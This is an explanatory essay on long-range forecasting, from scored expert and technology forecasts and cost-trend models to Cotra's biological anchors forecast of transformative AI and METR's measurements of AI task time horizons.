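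This is the best result for human judgment in any of these studies, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. But just three countries changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' lead depends largely on their forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions they thought forecasters had a fair chance of getting right. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, for reasons that people have studied for decades.

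Averaging the forecasts made them more accurate, as Lewis would expect, and helped most at 25 years. A more complicated method, which allows for forecasters knowing different things, did better than a plain average at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that special knowledge still matters over a decade, while most disagreement about more distant events may be noise.

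The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. If the chance of an event stays the same in every period, and the periods are independent, then

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − chance in one period)^(number of periods)

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance of an event within five years implies a 41% chance within 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more gave a 25-year probability lower than this formula implies. They may have thought the risk would fall, but Tetlock and colleagues suspect that they stayed too close to their first answer.

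In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely a nuclear war was within 25 years. The specialists on nuclear weapons said 11%, and the others said 18%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse. When a disaster hasn't happened, scores will always favor the people who gave it the lowest probability, whether or not they judged the risk well.

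### Scoring old technology forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser looked for a record of forecasts at least ten years ahead because his employer, Open Philanthropy, makes such forecasts when it awards grants. He mostly found reasons why such a record is hard to learn from (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). The predictions were often too vague to score, and even when they weren't, it could be hard to find out what had happened. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Muehlhauser usually had no simple baseline for comparison, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or easy. It was also unclear whether the forecasters had much to gain from being right.

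He then commissioned a new study from a firm that had already scored about 300 technology forecasts (Fye et al., 2013). In that earlier project, forecasts based on numbers were more accurate than the rest, and forecasts beyond ten years were less accurate than shorter ones. The new study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), drew 761 forecasts from 16 reports that governments, industry bodies and research institutes issued between 1964 and 2000. Her team could check 435 of them, and analyzed 423 after removing 12 with extreme errors.

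Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time.

| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Extended a measured trend | 78 | 49% |
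| Described a trend without measuring it | 36 | 42% |
| Built a model | 107 | 38% |
| Used games or scenarios | 128 | 31% |
| Asked experts | 58 | 17% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The first four methods listed beat guessing. Mullins concludes that the experts did too, but she only tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and counted it as better if it didn't. The experts' ten successes in 58 attempts are too small a sample to show whether they did better or worse than chance.

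The table doesn't show which forecasting method is best, partly because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, collected experts' predictions on many subjects. One was that soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the American army had introduced such a weapon, the bazooka, in 1942. Another group of experts might have done much better. The forecasts that extended a measured trend came from only three reports. NASA's forecasts about space succeeded 68% of the time, the United Nations' forecasts of urban and rural population 43%, and the Food and Agriculture Organization's forecasts about farming 20%. Since each report covered different subjects, we can't separate the effect of the method from the difficulty of the topic.

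Two of Mullins's other findings are also less encouraging than they sound. Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often as ten-year ones (37% against 34%), but a 30-year forecast could be off by nine years and still count as a success, while a ten-year forecast could be off by only three. She also found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, but only among the 236 forecasts whose events had happened by the time she checked. A forecast that flying cars would be commonplace by 2010 would count as a failure, but she couldn't include it in the average error because nobody knows how late it will be. Leaving out such forecasts hides much of the optimism in the record.

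Muehlhauser found this study hard to learn from too. It gives some support for relying on measured trends over expert opinion. 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, which is better than guessing, but Mullins couldn't find any combination of method, subject and time frame that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Studies of prices avoid most of these problems, because a price is already a number and many industries have recorded theirs for decades. Researchers can also test a rule on old data by *hindcasting*. They pick a past year, apply the rule using only data up to that year, and compare its forecast with the prices that followed.

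Most of this work tests two rules. The first is *Moore's law*, which researchers now apply well beyond computer chips to mean that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. The second is *Wright's law*, that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. It comes from the aircraft industry, where Theodore Wright described in 1936 how planes became cheaper to build as factory workers gained experience and got better tools (*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, 2016).

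Moore's law: cost = starting cost × e^(−*gt*)

Wright's law: cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made)^(−*b*)

Here *t* is the number of years, and *g* and *b* set how fast the cost falls. The two rules give the same forecast unless the growth rate of total production changes. For example, if production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year under either rule, because 0.8^½ ≈ 0.894.

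In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting to compare Moore's and Wright's laws with several other rules. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the two laws roughly tied for first place. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Agreement between them therefore gives a forecaster little extra reason for confidence.

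### How the error grows

A trend line by itself doesn't tell anyone how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond wanted to give each forecast an honest range, so they treated Moore's law as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the natural logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

A drift μ of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% a year. The shocks have a typical size *K*, and they are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. Under the usual trend-line method, each shock disappears the next year and the cost returns to the line. Nagy and colleagues had used that method, which Farmer and Lafond found less accurate, especially over short periods.

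A forecaster who estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes, and then forecasts *h* years ahead, should expect a typical error of

typical error in log cost = *K* × √(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* inside the root comes from the shocks that will build up between now and the forecast date. The *h*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift, since the effect of a small mistake in the slope grows every year. (The formula leaves out a correction for having to estimate *K*, which is small unless the record is very short.) The two terms are equal when *h* equals *m*, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, a wrong trend is a larger source of error than future shocks.

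Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

and the typical error is

0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.15 × √25.8 = 0.76

An error of 0.76 in the logarithm corresponds to a factor of e^0.76, or about 2.1. The next table gives this factor for other horizons, and for a forecaster who has only five yearly changes to work from, with shocks of the same size.

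| Years ahead | Typical error with 33 yearly changes | Typical error with 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 2.3 times | 4.5 times |

The longer record barely changes the factor at five years but halves it at 20 years. Many trends in AI capability are only a few years old, so they are closer to the last column.

To check the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of prices. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted value. This seems to be because unusually fast or slow progress in one year tends to continue into the next. They added a term for this effect and chose its strength to match the errors they had already observed.

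With that term, the typical error in the 2030 forecast for solar panels rises from 0.76 to 1.03 in natural log units, and an error of 1.03 is a factor of 2.8. The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.13 per watt. The chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5%, compared with just over 1% under the simpler formula. Investors would want a much narrower range, but this one is more useful than a narrow, unchecked range because Farmer and Lafond have checked it against thousands of cases.

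Their method also combines the two approaches to forecasting. The drift is a very simple model of one technology. Evidence of how far to trust it comes from testing the same model on dozens of other technologies, which takes an outside view of trend lines themselves.

### Models against experts on energy costs

Farmer and Lafond didn't compare their rule with human forecasts, but Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The human forecasts came from *expert elicitations*, surveys in which specialists give a best guess and a range for future costs. The model forecasts came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. They produced forecasts from various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019.

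The models' ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle forecasts were closer to it. In separate forecasts for 2030, the experts again mostly gave narrower ranges than the models. This is consistent with *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which reports that reviews of old forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with the true value outside their range too often.

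But for almost all of the six technologies, every method underestimated progress, the models as well as the experts. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as many governments adopted new policies and markets shifted. The same policies may have pushed several of the technologies off their old trends at once, so the six cases provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

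Experts can change their minds quickly after such a surprise. In the five years after a 2015 survey, wind power costs fell far faster than the experts had predicted. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

A forecaster can't correct for this just by expecting more progress than experts do. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. In their own hindcasts, progress at horizons beyond 11 years was slightly slower than the trend implied, the opposite of what Meng and colleagues found.

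Complicated models did not do well either. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, point out that most of the large, detailed models of whole economies that governments and researchers use to plan energy systems have overestimated the cost of renewable power and underestimated how much of it people would build. Way and colleagues instead forecast solar power, wind, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that make hydrogen from water) with simple probabilistic methods that researchers had already tested on more than 50 technologies. The rules that did well in these studies were short formulas with few settings to adjust.

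Way and colleagues base their forecasts on how much of each technology people build. They conclude that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping them, even before counting damage to the climate. Their argument relies partly on Wright's law, which suggests that building more solar panels makes them cheaper. If costs instead fall with time, and production merely grows alongside, building faster wouldn't make them fall sooner. It is hard to tell from price records which explanation is right, because production has usually grown steadily, so forecasts based on production and on time have been nearly the same. Wright's law could therefore predict costs well for decades even if building faster did nothing to lower them.

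### From falling costs to arrival dates

Farmer and Lafond studied an unusual group of technologies. They started with 66 and used the full record to drop 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Their results therefore leave out the errors a forecaster would have made by extending an early fall in one of those 13 costs. Of the remaining 53 technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals, such as polystyrene and aluminum. They also chose their data mainly by what was available, and a product has to sell for many years before anyone can compile its prices, so inventions that failed early left almost no data to test.

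This matters a great deal to someone asking whether an invention will ever work, but less for solar panels, which had been getting cheaper for 33 years when Farmer and Lafond made their forecast. In 1956, solar cells cost $256 per watt, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. Someone at the time could have looked up that price, but the trend that later made solar power predictable didn't exist yet.

Even a good trend in cost can leave the date of adoption uncertain by years. Suppose a company will start covering delivery vans with solar panels when they cost 15 cents per watt. Farmer and Lafond's middle forecast has panels reaching that price in 2030. The typical error of 1.03 in the logarithm of cost equals about ten years of decline at 10% a year, so the company shouldn't be surprised if panels reach that price in the early 2020s or only around 2040.

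The company knows which price it is waiting for. If the target could instead be anywhere from 10 to 20 cents, that would add about seven years of uncertainty, because a price falling 10% a year takes about seven years to halve. An uncertain target matters less when the trend is faster. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, so a factor of two in the target would have moved the date by less than 18 months. But among the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, the size of the shocks rose almost in proportion to the speed of improvement, so a faster trend does little to reduce the part of the error that comes from the trend itself.

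Forecasting the effects of a technology is harder still. The large energy models underestimated how much solar and wind power people would install, even though data on real power plants, prices and customers were available.

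## What did the biological anchors forecast of 2020 get right and wrong?

Forecasters can measure how fast computing power is growing, but they don't know how much of it transformative AI will require. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated that amount by comparing the training of an AI model with the human brain and its evolution. She then estimated when developers could afford that much computation, and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

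By early 2026 that date looked late to most people who follow the question. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thinks Cotra built a good model and put one badly wrong number into it. Other critics think the comparison with biology was unsound.

### Estimating the target

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could train a single AI model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. She measured training in *FLOP*, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ of them. Her main estimates used a formula with three parts:

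training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

A *horizon* here is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It is very short for a model learning to predict the next word, but might be years for one learning to run a company. Horizons are measured in seconds of experience, each being the amount of data a person would take in during one second, so a fast computer can get through many of them in one real second. Cotra assumed that doubling a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, would raise the number of horizons needed to train it by about 74%.

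She guessed that the model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. If each horizon lasts 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, and the model needs 10¹⁴ of them, training takes

10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

That is about 300 billion times as much as GPT-3. But Cotra thought the horizon could be anything from a second to several years, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. So she used short, medium and long versions of the estimate, along with three other comparisons. The medians below come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

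| Anchor | What training is compared with | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with horizons of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with horizons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
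| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with horizons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Something larger still | Not estimated | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because companies could already afford that scale of training. AlphaStar, the program that played StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If that much computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. So she ruled out targets below that level and discounted those up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

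### Estimating the date

To turn a target into a date, Cotra needed to know how quickly developers would get more *effective compute*. Epoch AI defines this as the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A new algorithm that needs half as much computation to reach the same result doubles a training run's effective compute.

In Cotra's forecast, three trends increase effective compute. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and levels off after falling a millionfold. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. These trends multiply effective compute by about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3 a year, respectively.

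The full model combines the trends with the whole spread of possible targets. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's first review of the report, gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The chance can never go above 90%, because Cotra assumed that if no anchor was large enough, transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century.

A much simpler version comes close to the same median. Start in 2020 with GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, and set the target at 10³⁵, a little above the medium-horizon anchor. Effective compute then has to grow by twelve *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. At Cotra's rates it grows by 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 times a year, so the wait is

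12 ÷ log₁₀(2.4) ≈ 32 years

This gives 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares Cotra's rates with newer estimates based on Epoch AI's data. These put growth in physical computation at 3.6 times a year, and the gain from algorithms at 3.0, so effective compute grows by about 10.7 times a year. (He also says that the old forecast was 3.6 times a year. That seems to be a slip, because Cotra's factors multiply to 2.4, and 3.6 is the newer figure for physical computation alone.)

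| Growth rates used | Physical computation | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to grow 10¹² times | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 32 | 2052 |
| Newer figure for algorithms only | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 16 | 2036 |
| Newer figure for physical computation only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Newer figures for both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander writes that misjudging one parameter, by which he means algorithmic progress, can ruin a whole project. The table shows that the growth of physical computation matters nearly as much. He credits Cotra with coming close on spending and prices, but her model didn't account for developers training their models for longer and longer. The comparison is a little unfair to her because, as Epoch AI notes, she expected training runs to grow rapidly up to 2025 and used the slower rates only after that.

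Errors in growth rates have such large effects because they compound every year. If Cotra had set the target ten times too high, her date would have been less than three years too late. But her yearly factor for algorithms was too low by a factor of about 2.3 (3.0 ÷ 1.3), which compounds to a factor of more than 600,000 over 16 years.

Most of the errors that Alexander listed made growth look too slow, so they added up. People sometimes defend long chains of estimates by saying that the errors partly cancel, but that requires errors in different directions. If someone multiplies five guesses, each typically off by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer is typically off by a factor of about 4.7 (2^√5). If all five are off in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 32 (2⁵).

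### Where the figure for algorithms came from

Cotra warned that she had done very little research for this figure and had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

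A halving every 16 months is a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3 because researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and then make its training more efficient. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These were reasonable arguments, and she added that some readers would want to raise the figure instead. In the simplified model, the unadjusted figure gives 2045, so about seven of the 16 years between 2036 and 2052 come from her adjustment and the rest from the study itself.

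Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, where an easy task is one for which researchers have already made most of the obvious efficiency gains. Matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019, but improving the best AI models was still hard.

This explanation also raises a problem for the newer figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three fairly similar estimates for language models, in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months, a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025, and finds a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

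If algorithms had improved that fast since 2023 and continued to, the simplified model would reach its target between late 2026 and early 2028. It might, but repeating a result with less compute may be much easier than achieving it for the first time. Cotra's model depends on progress toward first-time results, since nobody has trained a transformative model yet. If the gain from better algorithms depends this much on the task, effective compute has no single growth rate, and it is misleading to say that Cotra simply chose the wrong one.

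### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with past forecasters and an imaginary Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer. He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive then.

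Yudkowsky's explanation is that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses barely helps us estimate how much the other needs. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts. That comparison looks silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing their computation would look just as silly if we knew how each turns it into intelligence.

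Yudkowsky says the arrival date of strong AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec and Cotra could graph only the first. Cotra meant her figure for algorithmic progress to cover the growth of knowledge, but Yudkowsky calls it a tunable parameter. He suspects it helped the model put strong AI thirty years away, as all such forecasts do according to an old joke known as Platt's law.

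Yudkowsky also tested the figure against the past. If better algorithms halve the computation needed only every two or three years, AI methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computation. He found this absurd, and the newer estimates suggest he was right to. If efficiency instead grows by a factor of 3.0 a year, methods became about 14 million times more efficient over those 15 years. But this larger gain doesn't fully resolve his objection, because some of the old methods might never have worked at any scale.

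The 20-watt comparison shows that a matching quantity needn't mean anything, but computation is more closely connected to intelligence than electricity is. By 2020 researchers had found that language models improved in a regular way as developers trained them with more computation, and Cotra relied on this kind of evidence. It supports her use of computation to measure progress, but it doesn't show that AI will become transformative at a level of computation set by the human brain.

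Yudkowsky also predicted that a version of GPT scaled up to the size of a brain would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, around the level he imagined for GPT-4. Language models have improved much more than that. Alexander concludes that the scaling of deep learning has held up and that the new approach Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared.

Some of Alexander's critics disagree. Since 2024, developers have made models much better by letting them use more computation to work through a problem before answering. GPT-5 probably needed only a few times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation needed about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's model did not account for this change in how computation produces ability. But developers still build these systems on large networks trained on text, so the change seems closer to an extension of the old approach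 than to the unfamiliar route Yudkowsky had in mind.

He was right that Cotra's forecast put AI too late. He argued that if deep learning would take until 2050, researchers would find a method that needed less compute long before then, and if deep learning worked sooner, the forecast would be wrong anyway. He appears to have guessed wrong about which route researchers would take, but his argument didn't depend on knowing that.

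### A date or a limit?

Yudkowsky argued that knowledge of how to build AI accumulates, so the cheapest method anyone can think of today will predictably look expensive later, and Cotra's estimates were therefore more likely to be too high than too low. But a forecaster can still learn something useful from a figure she knows is too high. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had recently defended the report on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of its details, but valued it because it suggested when a very expensive, unimaginative method would become affordable. He thought that by then somebody would probably have used that method or found a cheaper one.

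Yudkowsky replied that this assumes the computation-heavy method works at all. Moravec had forecast hardware correctly but wrongly assumed that people would know how to use it. Karnofsky thought something close to existing methods probably would work, given decades to improve them and enough computation to apply them crudely. So they disagreed largely about deep learning, and the evidence so far favors Karnofsky.

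But his defense makes the report harder to judge. If 2052 is only an upper limit, transformative AI in 2032 wouldn't count against it. Cotra had also argued that there could be easier routes, but she listed reasons why the model could be too optimistic. In the short run, for example, developers might have enough computation but lack suitable data or need time to satisfy regulators. She judged that these considerations roughly balanced and treated the result as a central estimate, which would be about 20 years too late if transformative AI arrived in 2032.

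Karnofsky's median was later still, around 2060, because he thought extraordinary claims about the near future should meet a burden of proof. Lewis might recommend a modest adjustment like this, since most people outside the field thought transformative AI was far off. But it moved his median further from the date most forecasters now find plausible. A forecaster who is unsure of her model has reason to widen her range of dates, but she needs a separate reason to move her median later.

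The argument about Platt's law is also odd, because Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of the outside view, was rejecting a detailed model on the grounds that earlier forecasts like it had failed. Karnofsky replied that the record was better than it sounded. Moravec had allowed for an error that would move his date to 2020, and Karnofsky thought this was impressive for a forecast made in 1988, when most people weren't expecting such AI at all. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, Moravec's original date will have been about 20 years too early and Cotra's about 20 years too late. Those errors wouldn't show that biological forecasts are always late, but they wouldn't give much reason to trust the method either.

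### Was it only one bad number?

Alexander's best evidence that the structure of Cotra's model was sound is a later version of the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended it to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. Alexander concludes that the model works when given the right growth rates.

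Crox's changes to the growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040, in the version of the model he used, to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That lowered the estimate of the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². The biological anchors were supposed to supply this estimate. If Crox is right, theirs was too high, and he corrected it by looking at what AI could do rather than at brains.

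Some critics object more generally to the way Cotra combined her anchors. They argue that averaging reduces random error when the estimates measure the same thing, but doesn't help when the estimates answer a badly chosen question. Their main example is the evolution anchor, because nearly all the computation it counts took place in worms, which seems to have little to do with how hard it is to design a mind. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result.

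Cotra spread her credence over six rival hypotheses, which is sensible when at most one of them can be right. Errors in the anchors therefore don't cancel out as they might in an average of six measurements of one quantity. From the smallest target to the largest, the first three anchors account for 35% of her weight and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the median falls in the medium-horizon range. Making the evolution anchor a million times larger would hardly move the median, though it would lower the chance of transformative AI this century.

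The worms barely affected the headline date, but the other anchors also added little support for it. The median depends mostly on one guess, that a transformative model will be about the size of a brain and will learn from experiences lasting hours or days. The paper's length of 169 pages and the number of anchors didn't make this guess more reliable.

Alexander thinks recent measurements rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet they haven't transformed the economy. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is how long it takes during training to tell whether a model has improved, while the newer measurements show how long a task the model can complete after training. Much of the training of current models consists of predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon. If these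 models can complete tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor, although developers now also train them on longer tasks. Cotra mentioned that several researchers thought short-horizon training might be enough for longer tasks, and gave this a 20% probability.

### Too narrow a range

The report's stated uncertainty was also open to criticism from the start. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, since with enough computation even simulating evolution becomes affordable. Alexander thinks this misses the point, because the useful part was estimating when that would happen. But Nostalgebraist also noticed that the forecast relied heavily on algorithmic progress, and that Cotra based her figure for it on a single study of image classifiers. Alexander now thinks this aside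 was the more important criticism.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had given a wide range of possible targets but had used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

Suppose Cotra had given a 50% chance to her own factor of 1.3 for algorithms, 25% to the 1.7 in her source and 25% to 3.0. In the simplified model, these rates give dates of 2052, 2045 and 2036. She would still have thought 1.3 the most likely value, but she would have had a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2045. Her median would have come seven years earlier because she allowed for error in a number she had hardly researched.

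Critics can reasonably fault her for this without hindsight, because she wrote at the time that she didn't trust the figure. Some also suspect that pressure to reach an unsurprising date affected her choices. A simpler explanation for the figure is that there was very little research to use and she had spent her time on the anchors.

It is harder to say whether Cotra's final probabilities were bad. According to Epoch AI, the model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander reports that Yudkowsky had offered 50-50 odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. If transformative AI arrives before then, we should multiply the odds favoring Yudkowsky's forecast over Cotra's by about six (0.5 ÷ 0.08). If it doesn't, we should multiply the odds favoring Cotra's by about 1.8 (0.92 ÷ 0.5).

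As of October 2026, transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say how large Cotra's error was. Alexander calls the corrected date of 2030 a success, by which he means that it matches what informed people currently expect. They may be wrong too, and many of them have used the same estimates of computing growth, so their agreement is not an independent check.

Cotra's growth rates can already be compared with six years of data, and they were too low if the newer estimates are roughly right. The anchors will take longer to test. If effective compute has grown by 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, it is now somewhat above 10²⁹ FLOP. That is already past the median for the lifetime anchor, which she had thought unlikely to be enough for transformative AI. If that rate continued, effective compute would reach the other medians in the years below.

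| Anchor | Date at Cotra's growth rates | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2044 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2047 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2051 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2057 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2068 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, the choice of anchor matters much less. The gap between the short and long horizons shrinks from 13 years to five, and even the evolution anchor is reached before the date Cotra originally gave for the short horizon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s after growth like this, her target will have been about right and most of her error will have come from the growth rates. If it arrives in 2027, her target will have been too high as well. And if developers pass 10⁴¹ effective FLOP and still can't build it, Yudkowsky will have been right that the anchors were the wrong measure, even though he expected AI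 to come sooner.

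## How far can measured trends in AI be extended?

Cotra had to guess how much computation transformative AI would need. Since 2025, forecasters have been able to work from a trend in what AI models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Horizons have doubled every few months. If that continues, extending the trend gives an estimate of when AI will complete tasks that take a skilled person a month.

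### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the time people needed was a strong predictor of whether a model would succeed. For each model, METR fits a curve:

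chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is ½. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (¼)^(1/β). METR's estimate of *h* for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. With a β of about 0.6, its 80% horizon is 1.2 hours.

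METR then plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates. On a chart where every doubling has the same height, the points lie close to a straight line. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought progress might have sped up in 2024. The best models at the time had horizons of around 50 minutes.

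A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The figure is also imprecise. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% range from 170 to 729.

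In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent estimates by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Other choices affect the estimates more. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, it would have been a better model, but its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to nine because the curve could then fall more steeply. Leaving out publicly available tasks gives an estimate of about seven hours.

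By May 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's task set could measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

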